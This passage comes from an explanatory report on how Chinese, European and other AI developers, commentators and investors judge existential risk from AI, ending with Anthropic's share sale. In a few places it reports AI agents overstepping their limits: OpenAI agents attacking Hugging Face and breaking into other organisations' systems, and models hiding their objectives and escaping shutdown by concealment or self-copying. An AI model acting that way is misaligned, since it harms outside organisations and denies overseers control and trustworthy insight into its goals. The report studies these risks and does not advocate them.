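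Amodei and Sam Altman published further essays on 30 November, and senior Chinese scientists and advisers discussed them at a forum in Hong Kong that week. Kanchwala's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* quotes Gao Wen, director of the Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen, as saying that "development is paramount". But Gao favoured restrictions on systems that could exceed their design limits or rewrite their own goals. Hubinger and Yudkowsky worry about such systems, so Gao seems to accept that the danger is possible but reject a general slowdown as the remedy.

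Gong Ke, who directs a research institute on AI strategy, wanted evidence and the market to set the pace. He compared AI with civil aviation, where strict safety rules coexist with innovation, and called for companies to report incidents. The comparison works well for failures that people can investigate. Aviation became safe partly because engineers studied crashes and corrected the faults, but nobody could learn from an accident that killed everyone. Xue Lan, who chaired the discussion, pointed out another weakness, which is that even the most advanced developers may be unable to predict when a system is about to exceed its safety limits.

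The panel was more positive about cooperation with the United States. After Xi and Donald Trump met in September, the two governments had announced a dialogue on AI risks and a way to notify each other of incidents. Gong wanted them to agree first on what counts as an incident. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development* reported that the state newspaper China Daily had also supported the dialogue, while accusing Amodei of trying to hold China back. Most of the reported Chinese support came from officials, academics and state media, not from companies. By early December it was unclear whether the dialogue had made any progress. The American Treasury Secretary and the Chinese Vice-Premier did not appear to have held a follow-up meeting at the November summit in Shenzhen, which both countries attended.

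### What public speech can reveal

Chinese experts seldom contradict the Communist Party's line in public, and some repeat messages on instruction. Logogram argues that they have considerable freedom when the leadership has not settled on a policy, and that their choice of subject is then some evidence of what they think. Huang, Zhou and Zhang made most of their remarks in Chinese, often in speeches to Chinese audiences, so they were probably not trying to reassure foreigners. Some experts may have wanted to appear far-sighted, but people in California have that motive too.

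Because Xi has called for AI to remain under human control, a scientist takes little political risk by warning about losing that control. Criticism of Amodei also fits the official line. A professor who makes either argument might believe it or might be saying what is expected, so it would be inconsistent to treat the warning as sincere and the criticism as propaganda, or the reverse.

In his essay, Liu stopped partway through describing the good future, which he had called communism, because he worried that censors would block the post. He then described the bad future freely. At least in this case, he treated communism, rather than the danger of AI, as the politically sensitive subject.

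Silence is harder to interpret. If people rarely speak publicly whatever they believe, their silence isn't evidence either way. Suppose 40% of the engineers at a company are worried about existential risk, but only one in fifty of the worried engineers says so publicly and all the other engineers say nothing. Among the silent engineers, 39.5% are worried, almost the same share as among all the engineers.

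Translation also makes Chinese views harder to interpret. The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", so an official who uses it might mean preventing an AI takeover, stopping hackers or both. Zhang Bo has warned of catastrophe if AI develops *zhuguan yishi*, literally "subjective consciousness". Logogram interprets this to mean that an AI has long-term goals, is aware of its own situation and can plan, though an English reader may think Zhang is worried about machines having feelings. On Logogram's reading, his warning is close to the usual argument for existential risk.

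A short post by Liu reads quite differently in two languages. In the South Korean news report *中 딥시크 개발자 "엔트로픽 AI 장악은 히틀러가 원폭 선점하는 격"* (박, 2026), Liu says that humanity has never hesitated to destroy itself, which sounds like a prediction of extinction. In Irene Zhang's longer translation, the same passage is about AI destroying his career.

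## Developers and commentators in continental Europe, India, Japan and the Gulf

The best-known AI developers in continental Europe reject warnings of human extinction. When Dario Amodei called for a slowdown in September 2026, several European companies accused American developers of protecting their lead, much as Chinese commentators did. Arthur Mensch, who runs the French company Mistral, and Yann LeCun, who left Meta to start a company in Paris, are the most prominent sceptics, though their reasons differ. Some European researchers are as worried about extinction as anyone in California. There is much less evidence of what developers in India, Japan, the Gulf and Africa think.

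### Arthur Mensch

Mensch worked at Google DeepMind before he co-founded Mistral in 2023. According to Fortune (2024), he told the New York Times in April 2024 that the rhetoric of AGI was "about creating God", and that as a strong atheist he did not believe in AGI. The comparison may explain why AGI excites some people, but it gives no reason to think that a machine can't match people at cognitive work, since a belief held with religious fervour can still be true.

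By May 2026 Mistral's leaders spoke quite differently about AGI. After Pope Leo XIV called for the world to "disarm" AI, Mensch replied that Europe needed its own capabilities as long as its rivals threatened it, according to Clubic's *Le patron de Mistral répond au pape sur la guerre de l’Europe*. In the same week Guillaume Lample, Mistral's chief scientist, said that AGI or superintelligence would probably appear very soon and that Europe must have access to it. tportal's *Šef europskog AI diva proturječi Papi* reports that Mensch, too, wants Europe to develop and use both. Mensch did not make Lample's prediction himself and may still doubt that AGI is close, but he no longer seems to dismiss it as a matter of faith.

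He seems to expect more from AI than he did in 2024, but he doesn't seem more worried about existential risk. During the AI summit in Delhi in February 2026, he called extreme risks "science fiction" and described the warnings as a calculated diversion, according to the Greek newspaper Ta Nea. On 8 October, he told the French radio station France Inter that the theory that AI could destroy humanity didn't mean anything, according to Journal du Net's *Arthur Mensch affirme que Mistral va rattraper les géants américains de l'IA*.

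Mensch is more concerned about the people who own AI. In Delhi he said that the real danger was AI's influence on how people think and vote, and that the companies able to exert this influence were the ones talking about catastrophe. According to École Polytechnique, the French engineering school, he had argued in January that people empathise with AI systems, which makes the systems unusually persuasive. On France Inter he said two or three companies might export a technology that creates most of the world's growth. Liu Shengyu, the DeepSeek engineer, also fears a few companies controlling AI more than AI that nobody controls.

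Mensch also dismisses loss of control on technical grounds. He told France Inter that AI "is still software" and that its operators can disconnect the machines it runs on. ABC Color's *Mistral AI alerta de riesgo de concentración en IA* (2026) reports that he blamed poor design and supervision for the recent cases of agents exceeding their instructions. He evidently expects operators to be able to stop agents even when they behave unpredictably. He told CNBC in September that agents with many tools "can go and do things that you do not expect", according to *'A cover for the negligence'* (Constantin, 2026), and Mistral gives its business customers systems for monitoring them.

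Most machine-learning researchers in Field's survey did not share this confidence. Switching a system off may not work if its operator notices the problem too late, perhaps because the system hides what it is doing, or if the system has copied itself onto other people's computers.

The argument is particularly awkward for Mistral because it publishes its models. When Mensch spoke, the company was planning to release the weights of its new model, Mistral Large 4, on 26 October. The weights are the settings a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model. Mistral can shut down its own servers, but not the copies other people have downloaded. Mensch presumably believes that Large 4 can't do serious harm, in which case this lack of control matters little. But he also said that Mistral was months away from catching up with the American leaders, whose agents had already broken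 into other organisations' systems.

### Yann LeCun

A study could count LeCun as European or American, depending on its method. He is French, but he has long been a professor at New York University and worked for Meta from 2013 until late 2025. His company, AMI Labs, is based in Paris and raised $1.03 billion from investors including Nvidia and Jeff Bezos, according to Observer's *How Yann LeCun’s Startup Challenges the Logic Behind Today’s A.I. Race* (2026).

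LeCun's best-known argument is that language models are a poor route to human-level intelligence. A language model writes one token at a time, and each token is a word or part of a word. In talks in 2023 he argued that if each token has a probability *e* of putting the answer permanently off course, an answer of *n* tokens stays correct with probability (1 − *e*)ⁿ. If *e* is 0.1%, that probability is 90% for 100 tokens, 37% for 1,000 and less than 1% for 5,000, which implies that long tasks should be almost impossible.

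LeCun's formula assumes that a model never recovers from a mistake. This assumption fails for a model that runs its own code and fixes the errors. Mensch says that Large 4 can work autonomously "for hours and hours", which it probably couldn't do if the formula applied to it. Europe's two leading sceptics therefore disagree about what language models can do.

LeCun argues more broadly that language models learn mostly from text and understand the physical world badly. AMI Labs is building "world models", which learn from cameras and other sensors, predict the result of each possible action and choose the action with the best result. At a Paris technology conference in June 2026, he called better language models "kind of a slow way" to make progress. He hoped his own approach might go "perhaps all the way to human intelligence", though not within a year.

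In February LeCun had said that AGI might not appear in his lifetime. He was 65 in June, and a Frenchman of that age can expect to live about twenty more years, into the mid-2040s. The median respondent to the 2024 AI Impacts survey gave even odds of high-level machine intelligence by about the same time, so his timeline cannot be the main reason he is so much less worried than those researchers are.

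He also thinks engineers can control AI as it improves. In Seoul on 12 October he called an AI takeover science fiction and said that, with proper safety standards, developing AI was safer than building jet aircraft. According to 박's report for the South Korean site iNews24, he expects AI to advance gradually in many separate fields, which would rule out the sudden arrival of a system able to dominate humanity. He said that current AI mostly reproduces what people already know, except in mathematics and software development.

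That exception weakens his argument because mathematics and software are a large part of AI research. AI that was still bad at physical tasks such as folding laundry might therefore set off an intelligence explosion. LeCun might reply that progress would stall without an understanding of the physical world. The researchers Field and colleagues interviewed disagreed about whether AI would need some kind of breakthrough first.

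LeCun's own project, AMI Labs, is trying to build systems that plan ahead and anticipate the effects of their actions. Arguments for existential risk usually concern such systems. LeCun has long answered that designers can write safety constraints into the goals a planning system pursues. Researchers who fear misalignment doubt that anyone knows how to write goals and constraints that a very capable system could satisfy only in harmless ways.

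The same disagreement lies behind LeCun's account of the Hugging Face attack. *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026) reports that he told Fortune he was not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity and had "zero concerns" about the recent incidents. He said the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do", but that OpenAI had put them in badly designed sandboxes, isolated environments that should have kept them away from outside systems.

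Amodei had said that nobody asked the agents to attack Hugging Face. Both descriptions can be true, because the agents were pursuing a task in a way their makers did not intend. This closely resembles Stuart Russell's worry about systems that follow requests too literally. LeCun is right to call the attack preventable, since better sandboxes would probably have stopped it. But one of the world's richest AI companies did not prevent it, and LeCun says that many AI companies lack a basic understanding of cybersecurity. There is more reason for concern if careless companies build more capable agents.

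LeCun and Mensch also explain the American warnings differently. Mensch thinks companies that have spent heavily on their models talk up the danger to keep competitors out. LeCun has made that accusation too, but in October he called Amodei "completely deluded" and the warnings the worst marketing campaign imaginable. He blamed "paranoia" among AI company staff on effective altruism, a philanthropic movement in which many people prioritize AI risk. If Amodei believes what he says, the warnings are not simply a commercial tactic, although they could still benefit his company.

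### Distrust and dependence

Other European companies questioned American motives. *Europe's AI firms, playing catch-up, challenge US calls for slowdown* (Loeve, Howcroft and Ersen, 2026) reports that Mistral accused some established companies of seeking regulation that would favour them over competitors. Raphael Auphan of Proton, a Swiss privacy software company, called the proposals "totally self-serving". The French finance minister, Roland Lescure, said he could clearly see that it was in the leaders' interest to make everyone behind them slow down.

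Amodei wanted an exemption from competition law so that leading developers could agree on safety measures. Kristian Kersting, an AI professor at the Technical University of Darmstadt, objected more specifically that if a few companies decide what counts as dangerous, choose the inspectors and escape competition law, the result is no longer genuine regulation. Someone who put the chance of extinction at 50% could fully agree with him, and might want a public authority in charge even more.

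Clément Delangue, who heads the French-American company Hugging Face, said it was time to accelerate, although OpenAI's agents had attacked his company two months earlier. He still endorsed Amodei's plan to put independent evaluators inside AI companies. His position is consistent if he thinks secrecy and poor oversight, rather than speed, caused the attack.

European companies have commercial interests too. In the same month that it rejected a slowdown, Mistral announced that it had raised €3 billion. It sells independence from American suppliers, and Mensch has argued for that independence increasingly often. In an October column for *Le Monde*, he pointed out that Anthropic had cut off access to two of its models in June and later restored it without asking anyone in Europe (ITPro, *Europe must invest in its own AI companies*). He also warned that Europe would get only "leftovers" if it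 gave up on frontier AI, and the head of the German translation company DeepL agreed that "we need our own models" (Constantin, 2026, *Mistral and DeepL CEOs push back on Europe quitting frontier AI*).

Dependence on foreign AI is a problem for European businesses, though customers don't always care about it. The German search engine Ecosia replaced Mistral's models with Chinese ones and said this halved its costs and improved performance, according to DCNews' *CEO-ul unei companii AI avertizează*. The German government still wants to help create at least three leading European AI laboratories by 2030. If it succeeds, Europe will be less exposed to the decisions of AI companies in San Francisco, but the added competition will give the new laboratories a reason to develop AI quickly.

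### Europeans who are worried

Europeans were among the first to take existential risk seriously. The philosopher Nick Bostrom is Swedish, and the investor Jaan Tallinn, who helped build Skype, is Estonian. Both did much of their work on the subject through British or American institutions, so their careers are weak evidence of opinion in Sweden or Estonia.

Researchers who stayed in the region disagree. *Svenska Dagbladet* polled 50 Nordic researchers and experts. Three of them, all mathematics professors at Chalmers University of Technology in Gothenburg, put the chance of existential catastrophe before 2050 at 60% to 80%, according to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*. Other respondents called the risk low and the evidence very weak, and a third group thought nobody knew enough to estimate it.

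The three most pessimistic answers came from one university, which is unlikely to be a coincidence. Olle Häggström, a professor of mathematical statistics at Chalmers, published a book in 2016 about the dangers of future technologies, including superintelligence, and has argued about the subject in public since. Colleagues there may have persuaded one another, as people seem to have done in the Bay Area, even though Chalmers has no AI company nearby.

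A group of Norwegian experts took a position between Mensch's and that of the Chalmers professors. *Kan KI utslette oss?* (Resvoll, 2026) reports that they did not expect a future like the *Terminator* films any time soon but warned about out-of-control autonomous systems.

### India, Japan, the Gulf and Africa

India hosted the AI Impact Summit in Delhi from 16 to 21 February 2026. The country's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced $250 billion in investment pledges for AI infrastructure, and organisers expected more than 70 countries to sign a declaration that AI fulfils its promise only when humanity shares the benefits. The declaration puts access first, but it is weak evidence of developers' views because its signatories were governments, and dozens of them had to accept the wording. Mensch also spoke in Delhi, but his remarks are evidence of French opinion. Reliable first-hand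 statements about existential risk by Indian model developers are hard to find, so it is unclear whether they rank it below access, jobs and support for Indian languages.

The same is true of the Emirati company G42, AI researchers in Africa, and developers in Japan, including Sakana AI.

Eric Xing is a partial exception for the Gulf. Xing, the Carnegie Mellon professor who doubts that AI would make it easy to build a pathogen, also became president of the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi in 2021. The university released a reasoning model with G42 in 2025, so he has been a developer in the Gulf as well as an American academic. But his doubt about pathogens came from his knowledge of biology and did not depend on his work in the Gulf.

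### Whether being behind makes people worry less

Daniel Abbou, who heads Germany's AI industry association, said the debate about slowing down was "irrelevant" for European companies because they first had to catch up. Like the chip shortage in China, this is a good reason to oppose a slowdown but a poor reason to think extinction unlikely. The main reasons that Europeans and the Delhi summit's participants have given can be separated in the same way:

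| Reason | Given by | Effect on the estimated chance of extinction, if correct |
|---|---|---|
| Language models have basic limits | LeCun | Lowers it, at least until someone finds a better design |
| Operators can switch AI off | Mensch | Lowers it |
| American companies gain from fear | Mistral, Auphan, Lescure | Makes their warnings weaker evidence |
| Europe depends on foreign models | Mensch, DeepL's chief executive | None |
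| European companies are behind | Abbou | None |
| Everyone should share AI's benefits | The Delhi declaration | None |

Distrust of American companies is a reason to discount only one source of evidence about existential risk. Someone who ignores everything Amodei says still has to consider the warnings of Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

The survey results also don't fit the idea that people behind the frontier worry less. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, researchers who took their first degree in Europe gave the same median risk estimate as those who took theirs in North America, although nearly all the frontier developers were American. Many of these researchers had since moved, but if being behind had a strong effect, the two groups should still have differed somewhat. Sweden has no frontier developer, yet three of its professors gave some of the highest estimates anywhere. Their estimates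 show that people working far from the frontier can still be alarmed, though three people are too few to show that Swedes in general are worried.

LeCun is a counter-example in the other direction, because his opinion has stayed the same while his employer, his company's location and his distance from the frontier have changed. He rejected warnings of extinction as chief AI scientist at Meta, one of the largest American developers, and he still rejects them now that he has a start-up in Paris.

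## What investors say and do about existential risk

In October 2026 Anthropic told investors in writing that AI could endanger humanity's existence. Three weeks later investors paid more for its shares than it had first asked. Someone who fully believed the warning could still sensibly have bought the shares, because extinction would wipe out every other investment too. Investors' trades are therefore better evidence of what they expect from regulation, competition and profits than of how likely they think an existential catastrophe is.

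### Two analysts and two investors

On 10 September 2026, two days after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, Axios published the views of four people in finance, including two analysts, Naveen Sarma of S&P and Mandeep Singh of Bloomberg Intelligence. Sarma answered "No" when asked whether investors cared about an AI apocalypse. He knows what people ask him in meetings, but a fund manager who worried about extinction would have little reason to raise it with an S&P analyst, who could do nothing about it.

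Singh thought the publicity was useful, calling it "what you want when you are doing an IPO roadshow", the series of meetings in which a company presents itself to investors before selling shares to the public. Axios added that if AI is dangerous, companies and governments will have to buy more of it to defend themselves. That is plausible for hacking, where a customer can use one model to find weaknesses that another might exploit, but much less so for a superintelligence that nobody knows how to control, since no product on sale would protect the customer. Governments can also respond to danger by restricting sales. In June, Anthropic had to send senior staff to Washington to argue against an export control, and the cloud-computing analyst David Linthicum told Fortune (2026), "Heck yeah there's regulatory risk."

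Paul Kedrosky, an investor, told Axios that investors were "all over the map". Some feared that talk of doom would lead the White House to take a stake in an AI company, which could dilute existing investors' holdings. For example, if a company with 1,000 shares issued 100 new ones to the government, a 10% stake would fall to about 9%. Anthropic's prospectus also raises the possibility of nationalisation, according to *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026).

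Mark Malek, chief investment officer at the American firm Siebert, was "far less worried about AI ending humanity" than about operational or security failures that cost money. His example was CrowdStrike, a security company whose shares fell sharply after it released a faulty software update. He didn't call extinction impossible, and he found it "telling" that Anthropic's own founder had given a numerical estimate of the danger.

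Four people can't represent investors in the United States, let alone elsewhere. The subject does sometimes come up in conversations about money. In an interview for Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, Lauricella asked an analyst what risk the reports of rogue models posed to Anthropic's investors.

### Why extinction barely enters a valuation

The risk of extinction lowers the value of everything an investor could hold, so it gives her little reason to prefer one holding to another. Suppose an asset will pay 100 in ten years if the world survives and nothing otherwise, and the chance of catastrophe in that time is 10%. Its expected payoff is 90. A government bond that promises 100 on the same date also has an expected payoff of 90, because the government would be gone too. Gold would still exist after the catastrophe, but the investor wouldn't be alive to use it. A contract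 that promised a million dollars in the event of extinction would be worthless, since nobody would be left to pay or collect.

Unlike extinction, an outage can affect one company without affecting its competitors. If a company has a 10% chance of an outage that would halve its payoff from 100 to 50, its expected payoff is 95, while its competitor's is still 100. The expected loss is far smaller than from extinction, but an investor can avoid it by buying the competitor instead. Regulation usually affects more than one company, but an investor who fears it can move money from AI into something the new rules don't cover. This is probably the main reason people in finance talk about outages and laws when asked about existential risk.

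*Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (2026) explains that a risk can systematically affect share returns if it is common to many companies, investors can't avoid it by diversifying, and it changes either companies' expected cash flows or the returns investors demand. Extinction meets all three conditions. But economists usually detect such effects by comparing shares that are very exposed to a risk with shares that are hardly exposed, and every share is exposed to extinction.

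AI shares are still a special case, because AI is most likely to cause a catastrophe in the same circumstances in which it is most likely to make enormous profits. The following numbers are invented:

| Outcome | Chance | AI company pays | Grocery chain pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI disappoints | 50% | 50 | 100 |
| AI transforms the economy and people survive | 40% | 200 | 100 |
| AI causes a catastrophe | 10% | 0 | 0 |
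| Expected payoff | | 105 | 90 |

If catastrophe were impossible and its 10% probability were added to the middle outcome, the expected payoffs would be 125 and 100. The risk of catastrophe therefore lowers the AI company's value by 16% and the grocery chain's by only 10%. *Hedging the Singularity* (2026) makes this argument formally, starting from the premise that people buy AI shares partly as insurance against AI taking their jobs, since the shares should do well if their own work loses value. This demand raises the price of AI shares, and extinction risk offsets part of the increase. But even with the table's assumption that catastrophe follows one in five successes, the AI company has the higher expected payoff.

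The economist Tyler Cowen has asked people who expect disaster, "why don't you short the market?" Shapira discusses the question in *Trump and the AI Safety Vibe Shift, With Robert Wright*. A short seller borrows shares, sells them and hopes to buy them back for less, which works only if prices fall while there is still time to spend the profit. Cowen's question is therefore a good challenge to people who expect years of visible accidents and panics before the end, but a weak one to people who expect superintelligence to kill everyone without much warning.

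Interest rates are a better place to look. A lender who thinks there is a 10% chance of extinction within ten years should see a risk of about 1% a year that she won't be repaid or won't be alive to spend the money. If she would otherwise want 2% interest a year, she should now want about 3%. People who share her view should also save less and borrow more. Shapira, who takes the danger very seriously, lists interest rates in his notes as the point on which "Cowen has me". But inflation, government debt and expected growth can each move rates by a percentage point, so even a real effect of this size would be hard to recognise.

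Timing also matters in this calculation, which qualifies the first example. A 1% annual risk reduces the value of a payment due next year by about 1%, and of one due in thirty years by about 26%. So someone with a high p(doom) does have a reason to prefer assets that pay early. AI companies are not such assets, because their largest profits lie mostly in the future.

Investors may care about existential risk and still hold AI shares, because selling a share passes it to someone else without changing the risk. Refusing to buy has a slightly larger effect if enough people do it. In a 2009 study cited in *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?*, Hong and Kacperczyk found that institutions bound by social norms held fewer shares in alcohol, tobacco and gambling companies, and that these shares earned higher returns. If worried investors avoided AI in the same way, AI companies would find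 it a little more expensive to raise money, and investors who weren't worried would earn more.

### Named investors in California, Europe, Asia and the Gulf

Marc Andreessen, whose Californian venture firm has backed OpenAI, xAI and Mistral, called the fear of human extinction from AI a "category error" in *Why AI Will Save the World* (June 2023). He argued that living things want to survive because they evolved to, while AI is a computer program that didn't evolve and so has no reason to want anyone dead. This addresses the fear of a machine that hates humanity, but not the usual argument for existential risk, in which an AI resists shutdown only as a means to some other aim. His firm also helped to fund Leading the Future, a political group that opposes strict AI laws. Greg Brockman of OpenAI, another of the group's donors, had backed out of a second $25 million donation by early October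 2026, according to Shapira's notes.

Vinod Khosla, also in California, invested $50 million in OpenAI in 2019 through his venture firm. In *AI: Dystopia or Utopia?* (2024), he described losing the AI race to hostile countries, above all China, as a more pressing danger than AI turning on people. That ranking supports faster development by American companies, which would also benefit an early shareholder in OpenAI. But it depends on how likely each danger is, and someone who shares Evan Hubinger's estimate of extinction could agree with Khosla entirely about China and still consider AI the more pressing danger.

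Ian Hogarth, a London investor, had backed more than fifty AI start-ups, including Anthropic, when he wrote *We must slow down the race to God-like AI* for the *Financial Times* in April 2023. He thought such an AI could make humanity obsolete or destroy it, and that competition between a few companies was pushing them towards it without enough oversight. He proposed moving the most dangerous research from companies to a secure international facility. Two months later the British government chose him to lead the taskforce that became the AI Safety Institute.

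The Estonian investor Jaan Tallinn, an early backer of DeepMind, led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. He hoped that investors who cared about safety would gain some influence over the companies they funded. By April 2023 he doubted that this had worked. He told Semafor that it was good to have a company focused on safety, but that starting another AI company was also "proliferation".

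Masayoshi Son perhaps has the most at stake, since his Tokyo company, SoftBank, had put more than $30 billion into OpenAI by the end of 2025. Son told shareholders in June 2024 that superintelligence ten thousand times smarter than people would arrive within about a decade, and that he was born to bring it about. In December 2025 he told the South Korean president, Lee Jae-myung, that people would be roughly like goldfish compared with such a system. He saw no cause for alarm, because a machine doesn't live on protein and so would have no reason to eat people. However, people who worry about superintelligence mostly fear that it would disregard them, as Zeng Yi did when he compared humans to ants, and Son's goldfish comparison tends to support that fear.

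Kai-Fu Lee, who invests in Chinese start-ups from Beijing and founded 01.AI, wrote in *AI Superpowers* (2018) that there was no known route to AGI and that lost jobs and inequality were the urgent problems. The book came out before GPT-3, so it doesn't show what he thinks now. He also spent much of his career at American companies, so his opinions are only partly evidence about China.

Gulf funds have invested in AI companies but said little about existential risk. MGX, a state-backed fund in Abu Dhabi, has invested in OpenAI and xAI, and Qatar's sovereign fund has invested in Anthropic. We can't infer the funds' views on extinction from these investments, since Tallinn and Hogarth, who worry about it, have also bought shares in Anthropic.

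Among these six investors, the Californians are dismissive of existential risk and the Europeans are alarmed, the reverse of the usual regional difference. Six people are far too few to establish a pattern, and they are well known partly for their strong opinions. But all six had money in the industry, so they do show that a stake in AI doesn't determine what someone believes about it. They ranged from Andreessen, who thought the worry was confused, to Tallinn, who helped found the institute behind the 2023 call for a pause.

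### What Anthropic told its buyers

In September, Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) parodied the risk factors Anthropic's lawyers would have to write, starting with "no guarantee" that the company's products would not cause the collapse of civilisation. Anthropic published its actual risk factors on 26 October, and CBS News reported that they fill 93 of the document's 335 pages.

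The length of a company's risk section is a poor measure of how dangerous its technology is, though. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) includes a chart that puts Anthropic's section at about 69,800 words, compared with 50,400 for the quantum-computing company Quantinuum and 15,600 for Meta. Quantinuum's section is more than three times as long as Meta's, even though quantum computers aren't known as a threat to humanity. Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, told CBS News that companies commonly list a wide range of risks before they sell shares.

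Anthropic's disclosures are more unusual for their content than for their length. Nolan reports that the company acknowledged concern about existential risk "within our organization". It described models that have become better at hiding their objectives, which could make its measurements of their alignment less reliable. It also disclosed that four of its models had gained access to other organisations' systems during security tests, although it found no evidence that they had pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks. It conceded that its models' abilities might grow faster than its safety measures, while telling investors that its success depends on having the best models.

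Zvi Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic played down the danger in its S-1. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), he complains that the filing mentions existential risk only briefly, treats alignment mostly as an ordinary technical problem, and is written to make Anthropic sound as much like a normal company as possible. The wording is a compromise between legal and sales concerns, since shareholders can sue if a company leaves out a danger it knows about and that danger materialises, but dwelling on extinction may frighten buyers.

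Investors may learn more from the business plan than from the warnings. On Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic intends to have AI take over improving AI, and expects to lose to its competitors if it fails. Most of the researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed considered automating AI research one of the worst risks from AI. People who bought the shares were paying for that automation, whether or not they had heard the argument that it is dangerous. David Hsu of the Wharton School told CBS News that this was "not an ordinary technology risk" but a question of how the company is governed.

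Anthropic's shareholders will have little say in how it is governed. According to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026), the seven founders control 50.1% of the vote, and a separate trust elects four of the seven directors. Other shareholders can't force the company to slow down or speed up. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, which must weigh its shareholders' interests against the long-term benefit of humanity. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested this might lead some investors to pay less for the shares.

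Shareholders at older technology companies have mostly used their votes on AI to raise more immediate problems than existential risk. In December 2023, the investment firm Arjuna Capital asked Microsoft to report on the risks of AI-generated misinformation, and its proposal won about a fifth of the vote. Such a resolution suits misinformation because a company can measure it and act on it by the next annual meeting.

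Insurers have the most direct reason to estimate large losses, but extinction would produce no claims, and they too have concentrated on smaller disasters. The *Financial Times* reported in November 2025 that several American insurers, including AIG and WR Berkley, had asked regulators for permission to exclude AI from some policies. Insurance depends on most customers not needing to claim in any given year, and an executive at the insurance broker Aon said the industry could cover a $400 million loss at one company, but not ten thousand losses caused at once by one faulty model. Anthropic similarly warns in its prospectus that "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" might be able to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

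### The sell-off after the midterm elections

Technology shares fell steeply on 5 November 2026, two days after the Democrats won both houses of Congress. The Nasdaq Composite lost 5.56%, its largest fall in 19 months, according to *Democrats' election win spooks AI investors, hammering stocks* (2026). Nam reports in *Fears of an AI crackdown after midterms spark $2 trillion rout* that shares had risen the day before because investors were relieved that the result was clear.

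Investors and analysts attributed the sell-off to politics and construction. Melissa Brown of the investment-software company SimCorp said that some of the election winners wanted to slow the building of AI infrastructure, on which the growth in AI shares had largely depended. David Busch, chief investment officer of Trajan Wealth, cited regulation and resistance to data centres. Gina Hinojosa, the governor-elect of Texas, had promised to halt new data centres, and voters had rejected them in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, according to HeadTopics' *US tech stocks plunge as midterm wins for AI critics spark sell-off*. Voters complained mainly about electricity, water and noise.

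Existential risk also affects investors indirectly, through politics and public opinion. For people with money in AI, other people's fear of catastrophe may well be a bigger financial concern than catastrophe itself. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic congresswoman from Arizona, called for an immediate pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence, according to IBTimes UK's *Tech Stocks Just Crashed by $2.3 Trillion Over Fears of Democrats' Promise* (2026). An investor who thought extinction absurd could still lose money if enough politicians agreed with her. Gizmodo reported that Anthropic's finance chief had been meeting possible buyers in San Francisco before the share sale, and that, according to CNBC, the prospectus would present public hostility to AI as a "key risk factor".

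The fall in share prices fits this. Independent testing, which some Democrats wanted to require, or a pause should make a catastrophe less likely if it works, so investors who cared mostly about that danger would have had reason to be pleased. But a law that reduces the danger can still lower the value of AI shares. In the table above, suppose a new law halves the chance of catastrophe to 5%, moves the other 5 percentage points to the good outcome, and cuts the AI company's payoff in that outcome from 200 to 170. The AI company's expected payoff falls from 105 to 101.5, while the grocery chain's rises from 90 to 95. On 5 November, however, shares fell across the whole market. Either investors gave no weight to the gain in safety, or they gave it much less weight than their fear of slower growth.

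The election can't explain all of the decline in technology shares that autumn. Asianet Newsable's *BofA Says AI ‘Euphoria’ Is Over After Fund Managers Cut Tech Exposure* reports that an index fund of semiconductor companies lost 28% between early October and 17 November, and much of that period came before the election. Investors had begun to doubt that companies would earn back what they were spending on AI.

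Bank of America's monthly survey of fund managers recorded the change. In November, 169 managers with $461 billion between them took part. The share who held more technology than their benchmark, minus the share who held less, dropped from 37% to 12%, the largest monthly fall since 2006. Other answers moved in the same direction:

| Question | October | November |
|---|---|---|
| An AI bubble is the biggest extreme risk | 23% | 34% |
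| A large cloud company will announce spending cuts within six months | 30% | 52% |

Another 31% of the managers chose a credit crisis at the large cloud companies that run AI data centres, according to Teleborsa's *BofA, gestori hanno ridotto l'esposizione al settore tech nella misura più ampia* (2026). In September and October, when warnings of extinction were widely reported, the most common answer had been a disorderly rise in bond yields, according to Kommersant's *Bank of America* (2026). The question is about markets and allows only one answer, so a manager with a 10% p(doom) might reasonably have chosen the bubble. University College London's question about researchers' greatest worry has the same limitation.

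Michael Hartnett, the bank's strategist, summed up the managers' message as a call for companies to pause spending on AI. Ansari wants a pause to prevent superintelligence, while the managers want one to stop wasteful spending. Even so, if companies built fewer data centres because investors wouldn't pay for them, the most powerful models would probably arrive later, and shareholders might slow AI down more than the people who fear it have. Most analysts expected only a delay. Ben Barringer of the British firm Quilter Cheviot expected a pause in building but thought it too simple to call the Democrats bad for data centres.

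Nobody appears to have published a representative survey of investors' views on existential risk, worldwide or for any region. The Bank of America survey is global, but its question is about financial dangers, and its published results don't separate American managers from European or Asian ones. It is therefore impossible to say whether investors in Tokyo or Abu Dhabi are more worried about extinction than those in California.

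Fund managers also mostly invest other people's money, and those people may view the risk differently. In a Politico poll of 2,100 American adults from 13 to 15 September, 63% saw a real risk that AI would destroy humanity, and 48% wanted a pause in advanced development, according to Kommersant's *Politico*. Nam points out that many Americans own AI shares through pension funds and retirement accounts. Some of the money invested in AI must therefore belong to people who want advanced development paused.

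### The share sale

Anthropic went ahead with its share sale two weeks after the sell-off. The company had set a range of $70 to $78 a share on 10 November, but demand was strong enough for it to charge $83 and sell 980 million shares instead of 825 million. The shares closed their first day at just over $97, even as American share indexes reached seven-month lows, according to Stan (2026), in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*.

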